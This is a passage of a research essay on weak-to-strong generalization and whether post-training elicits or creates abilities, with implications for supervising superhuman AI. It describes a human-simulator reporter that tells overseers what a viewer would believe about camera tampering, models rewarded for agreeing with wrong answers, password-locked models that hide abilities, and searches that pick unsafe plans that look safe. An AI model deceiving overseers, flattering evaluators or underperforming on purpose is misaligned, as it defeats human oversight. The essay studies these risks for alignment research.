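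The 15-point rise probably overstates the effect. Elsewhere, the paper lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model on the same benchmark, taken from another group's evaluation, and 91.8% for a version with 13 trained numbers. The lower starting score may therefore be largely due to the prompt or the expected answer format. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full improvement.

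Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Wu and colleagues' tests with truncated questions suggest that it did. A tiny update can therefore bring out memorized material as easily as a general skill, but it has little room to memorize the examples in the new training set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses updates of this kind, some with a single trained number, to prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

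Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that covers prompts, training data and weight changes together. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a list of new parameters, and its contents count toward its length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers tried many programs and kept the shortest they found for each score.

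A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many as reaching 72.2%. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept rising until the program was about 6 gigabytes long.

These figures add to the evidence that a strong ceiling can overstate pretrained knowledge. Training may need to supply only a few hundred bytes for a model to beat a mediocre supervisor, but megabytes for it to reach the ceiling.

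A short program proves that the model already contained most of what it needed to reach the score, but a long one proves much less because there may be a shorter one that nobody has found. The number of parameters in an update is likewise only an upper limit on how much information it holds. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tries to measure directly how many bits an update stores about its training examples.

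### Weak labels

EDL was built for fine-tuning where training and test labels come from the same source. With weak labels, it would count the supervisor's mistakes as information whenever the student could learn to predict them.

Sorting strings by their first letter, with a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the student starts at chance and its loss falls evenly over 1,000 weak labels. If the supervisor's errors are random, the student can't predict which labels will be wrong, so its loss can fall only from 1 bit to 0.72 bits per label, and its EDL is about 139 bits. If the supervisor instead mislabels every O and U string, a student that can tell the letters apart learns to predict every label. Its loss falls to zero and its EDL is 500 bits, even though it ends up no more accurate than the supervisor.

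One possible extension, proposed here and not an established method, is to train on the weak labels as usual but calculate the sum with true labels, which would be needed only for this scoring. The student's confidence would also need rescaling, because a student trained on labels with random errors ends up only 80% sure of answers that are always right.

| Supervisor's errors | Student's accuracy | Gain | EDL on weak labels | Same sum on true labels, rescaled |
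|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | +20 points | 139 bits | 500 bits |
| All O and U strings | 80% | 0 | 500 bits | 139 bits |

A large gain would point to recall or elicitation if the total on true labels is small, and to learning from the labels if the total is large. The investigator should stop the calculation where the student performs best, because once the student begins to copy its supervisor's mistakes, later steps would cancel some of the earlier ones.

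An investigator could calculate the total number of bits the student needs for the parcel task twice, once with real contents, such as goats and seeds, and once with made-up words. If the student needed 20 bits with real words and 400 with made-up ones to reach the same accuracy, its pretrained idea of living things would have reduced the total by about 380 bits.

### More frequent or newly reachable

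A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries and a model that never solves it look almost the same on an ordinary test. After training, both might solve it every time. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that only the second case should count as creating a capability. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce within a practical limit on tries and computing. Elicitation makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, while creation adds new behaviours to it.

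Their argument rests on a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. The best the model can do under that penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct solution has a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Training raises its probability to 7% if β is 0.5, to 60% if β is 0.2 and to 99.6% if β is 0.1. A benchmark would show a spectacular improvement, yet the model could already find the solution about once in 100 tries. A solution that started at one in a billion would still come up only about once in 45,000 tries at the weakest of these penalties.

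Li and Liu describe common behaviours as lying in "basins" and rare but findable ones in "tails". Behaviours that take a series of unlikely steps to reach lie behind "barriers". A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so where the tail ends depends on how many tries one allows. Li and Liu accept this and offer their idea as a way of thinking about gains, without a fixed way to measure it.

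They also argue that the name of the training method doesn't show how much the training supplied. Supervised training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before if a stronger model wrote the examples, while reinforcement learning may only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

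pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability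 to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this test. Answers in AIME, the competition used in several of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone picking numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. A model that guesses plausible numbers would do better, and one that guesses more widely gets more problems right at large k without reasoning any better. Training makes answers less varied, so guessing tends to favour the untrained model.

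Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the GSM8K results, but the check covered too few AIME problems to support a firm conclusion. Guessing is less of a concern for the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

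Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what follows from it. In a typical set-up, the model tries each training problem eight times. A problem that it solves even once probably has a per-attempt success rate p near 1/8, which makes its pass@256 practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A method that loses old solutions this way could still find new ones.

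They looked for new ones by tracking individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If the base model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 tries and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Running a second batch of tries with the base model would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved without the training.

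Their other experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the updates could only push the model away from what it had tried. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The updates may have made the model explore more widely and reach solutions that the base model would have found in a few thousand tries. In Li and Liu's terms, the training could still have raised the tail.

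*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model can solve but the trained model can't, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base version can do. Under the usual algorithm, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but after practising on easier problems it may occasionally solve it.

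Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that were not measurably linked to reasoning early in training but clearly were by the end, and interprets this as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A feature may also have been present in the base model without affecting its reasoning, in which case its later use would be closer to elicitation.

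Invented functions would give a clearer answer here too. Using problems whose answers are too long to guess, researchers could confirm that a model trained only on single functions never gets a combination right in thousands of tries. They could then reward correct combinations of two functions and test the model on combinations of three. Success on those would be hard to explain if training had only made an existing solution more frequent.

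### Reach in weak-to-strong experiments

The tasks in the original weak-to-strong experiments are badly suited to pass@k. Any model that varies its answers will soon get a yes-or-no question right or pick the better of two chatbot replies. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would find the best one within 256 tries more than 99.9% of the time.

An investigator would need tasks with long answers that a program can check, such as writing code. They would train a strong model on a weaker model's programs, then examine the problems that the strong model solves and the weaker one doesn't. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the strong model from before this training solves 90 of them at least once in 256 tries. Those 90 were already within its abilities. The investigator would give that earlier model a second batch of tries at the other 10 to rule out bad luck.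 If it still fails on some, the trained model may have learned to solve them from the weaker model's programs.

They would be only candidates, because a model can fail every try at something it is able to do. Without the password, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models might have failed hundreds of tries at tasks they could do. Sampling with several prompts, some with a few correct examples, makes such failures less likely. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples, to keep the comparison with the trained models fair, and so may have understated what the base models could do. Including examples would correct for this.

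## What each explanation implies for supervising superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues wanted weak supervision to bring out judgements that would help people control a superhuman model. The four they list are whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a reply follows the user's instructions, and whether code is safe to run. Ideally, developers would use these judgements to build a reward model for training later systems. Failing that, people could ask the model questions and treat its answers as advice. People would be the weak supervisor, and nobody would have true labels to measure the student against. How far to trust the student would depend on where its gain over its supervisor came from.

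### Recall

If the student only recalls answers, it should show no gain over its supervisor on questions that nobody has answered in writing. Suppose a superhuman model writes a million-line program. A student that remembers published security flaws could point out copies of them that a human reviewer would miss. But no document states whether this program is safe as a whole, so the student can't recall the answer.

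Recall could still help people supervise work in fields they don't know. Someone without medical training might label health questions badly and still train a student that gives the answers doctors have published. Demski (2025), in an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, puts the ceiling at roughly the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields is that of the top human experts. The same ceiling would apply to abilities the model learned from human demonstrations. A test of questions with published answers can't show what happens above that ceiling.

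### Elicitation and the human simulator

Elicitation is more promising, because the labels only have to show the student which of its concepts to use, but they may point to the wrong one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences by predicting what the camera will show after each possible series of actions and picking a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict the video, the system must represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore add a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

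The developers train the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two different reporters would fit these cases equally well. A "direct translator" converts the system's own representation of the vault into an answer. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only where the video would fool a person, which is where the developers need the reporter.

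Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it predicts them. Suppose the student weighs two hypotheses: that labels match the truth 90% of the time, and that they match what a person would believe 99% of the time. It then sees 20 labels, of which 18 are right and 2 repeat a typical human mistake. Each right label favours the second hypothesis by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and each mistake by 0.99/0.1 = 9.9. Together the labels favour the simulator by

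1.1¹⁸ × 9.9² ≈ 545 to 1

Training only on questions that people answer perfectly would remove this pressure. Both reporters would fit the labels equally well, so the outcome would depend on which one is easier to learn.

Demski suggests giving each weak label less weight and limiting their combined influence. If the 20 labels had a quarter of their usual weight, the ratio of 545 to 1 would shrink to about 5 to 1. But the labels would also provide less information about what the task is, so this helps only if the student already tends towards the truth. Demski does not think the change offers any more hope of superhuman performance.

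Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the system's internal state, since a simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

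Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried describing the evaluator to the student. They trained a Qwen model to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct, and also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a description that had not appeared in training. The model's accuracy was 74%, against 52% for a model trained the same way without the descriptions, although in three of the nine runs the model still tended to agree with wrong answers. A model of this size can surely add one-digit numbers, so the descriptions helped it use what it knew. The researchers knew exactly how their evaluator erred, but people supervising a superhuman model may not know how they themselves err.

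Training on easy questions can also indicate the right concept, but it is not reliable either. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on true and false comparisons of two numbers, then applied it to harder material. Like the unsupervised methods, it did worse when some other feature was more prominent than truth. Combining the two approaches solved only part of the problem. The researchers also point out that someone looking for malicious code will mostly have safe examples to train on, and that methods like theirs can fail when nearly all the examples are of one kind.

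### Why people may be easier to imitate than weak models

The students in existing experiments saw little in pretraining that would teach them how a small model makes mistakes. A future model will have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues call this difference "imitation saliency" and expect it makes their results too optimistic. Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that trend may not hold when the supervisor is human.

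One experiment tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The student could then imitate its supervisor by copying a word. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. Simulating a person is harder than copying a word from the prompt, so human supervision would not necessarily go this badly. But the experiment shows that a student can be able to do better and still gain almost nothing.

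Demski expects imitation of the supervisor's errors to return, even between models, if the gap in strength grows large enough. Reproducing an old games console exactly takes a much more powerful computer, and a student may likewise have to be far stronger than its supervisor to reproduce the supervisor's errors. Gains could therefore rise with the gap for a while and then fall, so extrapolating from the pairs tested so far is risky.

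Demski also notes that a student should find it easier to imitate its supervisor if its pretraining data contain a lot of the supervisor's output. Researchers could test this by pretraining two copies of a student and including plenty of the weak supervisor's text in only one. A much smaller gain in that copy would be a bad sign for human supervision, because every language model has trained on its human supervisors' writing. Burns and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which schoolchildren of about eight or nine would supervise the strongest available models.

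### Error correction

Error correction requires no superhuman knowledge, so it could still work on questions that nobody has ever answered. It works poorly when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, as in the string-sorting example. Burns and colleagues found the same with simple linear models trained on SciQ questions. A student that could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly barely improved on them. When the researchers added random mistakes to the supervisor's answers, the student removed the added mistakes and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

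The same holds for a group of human raters. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority of several hundred is almost always right. If the raters all make the same mistake on 20% of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters there are. A student that learns the regular part of their labels will have the same limit.

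People share some mistakes, such as rating a reply higher because it agrees with them. Harris and colleagues argue that students easily learn to exploit this preference because it is a simple rule that explains a large share of the labels.

These mistakes become more dangerous when a system searches for outputs that people will approve. Suppose a reward model is right about 99.9% of possible plans but gives its highest score to the other 0.1%, which look safe but aren't. If a system draws 5,000 plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, that plan will be unsafe 99% of the time. A large weak-to-strong gain on a test set wouldn't rule this out, since test sets measure average accuracy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their plan relies on the elicited concepts remaining accurate under this kind of search, or on developers needing only a little of it.

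### Complementary knowledge

When the supervisor is another model, complementary knowledge is likely to shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models from a public leaderboard on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in the same group. The overlap in mistakes, beyond that expected by chance, was greater among more accurate models. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

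Wrong answer keys could create a similar trend. Suppose 5% of the recorded answers on a ten-option test are wrong. Two good models will often both give the right answer to those questions and both be marked wrong. If their real mistakes are independent, Goel and colleagues' similarity score will be about 0.03 for two models with measured accuracy of 50%, 0.10 at 70% and 0.46 at 90%. The leaderboard models were not close to perfect scores, so wrong keys probably account for little of the trend among them, but they could badly distort the same measurement on the best models of late 2026.

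Forecasts avoid the problem because they can be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all give sensible odds will all look wrong when something unlikely happens. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

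Choosing a supervisor whose answers differ in meaning from the student's may not reduce the failures they share. Across 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that pairs whose answers were furthest apart in meaning failed together about as often as the closest pairs (0.139 versus 0.141, where 0 is chance).

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, complementary knowledge could account for at most about 1.2 points of a 3.3-point gain, so losing it would not end weak-to-strong gains. But convergence does harm in other ways. A second AI supervisor that repeats the first one's mistakes cannot correct them. AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model right on 71% of a set of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of those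 questions, the small Qwen model was right on 41% and Llama on 51%. Goel and colleagues found the same bias in all nine judges they tested, after allowing for accuracy.

These results come from models supervising models, but human supervisors may still know things that a superhuman model does not, especially what they want. The hidden preference for poems about the sun is an example, because even a very capable model could not have inferred it without labels. People's labels are almost always right about which of two poems they like, but can easily be wrong about which of two research plans they would prefer if they understood both.

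### Abilities that nobody demonstrated

Optimists about elicitation think it can take a model beyond what humans can demonstrate. A model may acquire superhuman knowledge by predicting text or through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might bring it out without anyone having shown the model how to use it. The best direct evidence for this is the AlexNet–DINO experiment, in which the student had seen no labels before the weak ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) is also somewhat encouraging. It reports recovering almost all of the performance gap in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Its method uses examples with true labels to learn when the weak supervisor is right, then trains the student on the labels it trusts. On superhuman tasks, the true labels would have to come from easier questions, and the method would depend on the supervisor being right in the same circumstances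 on the easier questions and the superhuman ones.

Sceptics reply that success on tasks people can do is weak evidence of success on tasks they can't. The largest students in the original experiments did about as well with five weak labels in a prompt as after full fine-tuning, which suggests that the knowledge was already easy to elicit. Jeon and colleagues found that students can perform worse than their supervisors on unfamiliar data. Demski argues that the usual explanation wouldn't cover a gain beyond anything in the pretraining data, which would have to come from the way transformers tend to generalize. Demski accepts that these tendencies are often useful, since chatbots answer questions nobody has asked before, but calls them "alien" and sees no guarantee that they match what people intend.

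The published evidence favours the sceptics. The DINO result shows that elicitation without demonstrations is possible, but people can recognize a goldfish without help, and people chose the photographs DINO learned from. Nobody has shown this for a concept that people can't apply themselves.

Some researchers at AI companies nonetheless plan to rely on weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that better weak-to-strong methods could train its research agents to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks, such as how well a model scopes a research project. Wen and colleagues wrote that a general solution would make it possible to work on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. They also expect agents to produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and suggest training the agents to be understandable. The method with a PGR of 97% is not yet that general solution, since another of the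 agents' methods failed to improve a production model. The agents also found their methods by checking scores based on true labels, which fuzzy tasks lack.

Burns and colleagues' plan has a related gap. They assume developers can align a model that does alignment research without first settling hard questions about human values. But the model may encounter those questions in its work, and people would then be supervising it on the subject where they are least able to recognize a right answer. Developers could avoid this for a time by giving the model only uncontroversial problems.

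### Tasks whose answers people can check later

A fairer test would use tasks on which the model is better than its supervisors and the correct answer can be established later. Mathematics now offers such tasks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Claude had no published proof to recall. Few people could judge such a proof unaided, so most mathematicians could serve as weak supervisors for work at this level.

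An experiment might ask people, or a small model, to label proposed proofs as valid or flawed, and train a strong model on those labels. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formally written proof, would supply the true labels. Unlike a benchmark's answer key, the checker makes practically no mistakes about the formal proof, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original one did. The investigator should look closely at flaws that nearly all the human labellers missed, because a strong model that had learned to predict human opinion would miss them too.

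Board games would allow a stricter test of latent capability. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, became superhuman by playing against itself, without any human games. Researchers could train a probe on such a program's activations, using amateurs' opinions about which side is winning as labels, then compare the probe's answers with the results of strong play from the same positions. The program could not be recalling human judgements or drawing on human demonstrations. But it would also have learned nothing about how amateurs think, so imitating them would probably be much harder for it than for a language model.

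Forecasting involves messier questions, closer to those that governments and companies face. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Models are not yet clearly superhuman at this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best systems level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, but not reliably better. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

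Live contests avoid this problem and show similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August in another contest open to both humans and bots.

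A model that only matches the best forecasters is strong enough for a weak-to-strong experiment if ordinary people supervise it. These people would give odds on several thousand open questions, and the model would train on those odds. Once the outcomes were known, the investigator would score the people's odds and the trained model's forecasts. The comparison should also include the model's forecasts from before this training.

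The student must not see market prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none reliably beat the market price it was given. A model can therefore score very well on market questions by repeating what a human crowd believes, as a human simulator would. Questions generated from databases have no market price to copy.

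Luck can also hide a student's advantage over its supervisor. Suppose every event has a 60% chance, the supervisor always says 50% and the student always says 60%. The student's squared error is lower by only 0.01 on average, and that advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Testing the student only on questions that people got wrong is misleading, because even an ideal forecaster would look bad on many of them through bad luck. The investigator should instead choose in advance a kind of question on which people err consistently. For example, if people usually overestimate the chance that a leader will leave office, a student that imitates them will overestimate it too.

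### Judgements nobody can check

Success in these experiments might not carry over to fields where people can't check the answers, because being able to check answers also changes what a model learns. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) attributes superhuman skill in games and formal mathematics to training with reliable verifiers, which show whether a game was won or a proof is valid. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, was trained on millions of problems, with Lean used to check its proofs. A model trained this way probably has a clear concept of a valid proof, and a few weak labels may be enough to elicit it. In science, strategy, law and medicine, people can't check superhuman work this reliably. Much of the feedback in those fields is human approval, which would make "what a person would approve" a more prominent concept in the model than correctness.

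Researchers also use true answers when they develop a method, to choose settings, decide when to stop training and discard methods that fail. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data can't always show whether a supervisor will help, which suggests that this dependence is hard to remove. A partial remedy is to fix every detail of a method on some checkable tasks, apply it once to a very different one, and look at that task's true answers only afterwards. A method developed on proofs that also worked on forecasts would be more likely to work on a legal argument or a safety plan. But it would still have passed only on questions with definite answers, and people don't agree on what would make an answer right for some of the judgements they most want from a superhuman system, such as whether a plan is wise.
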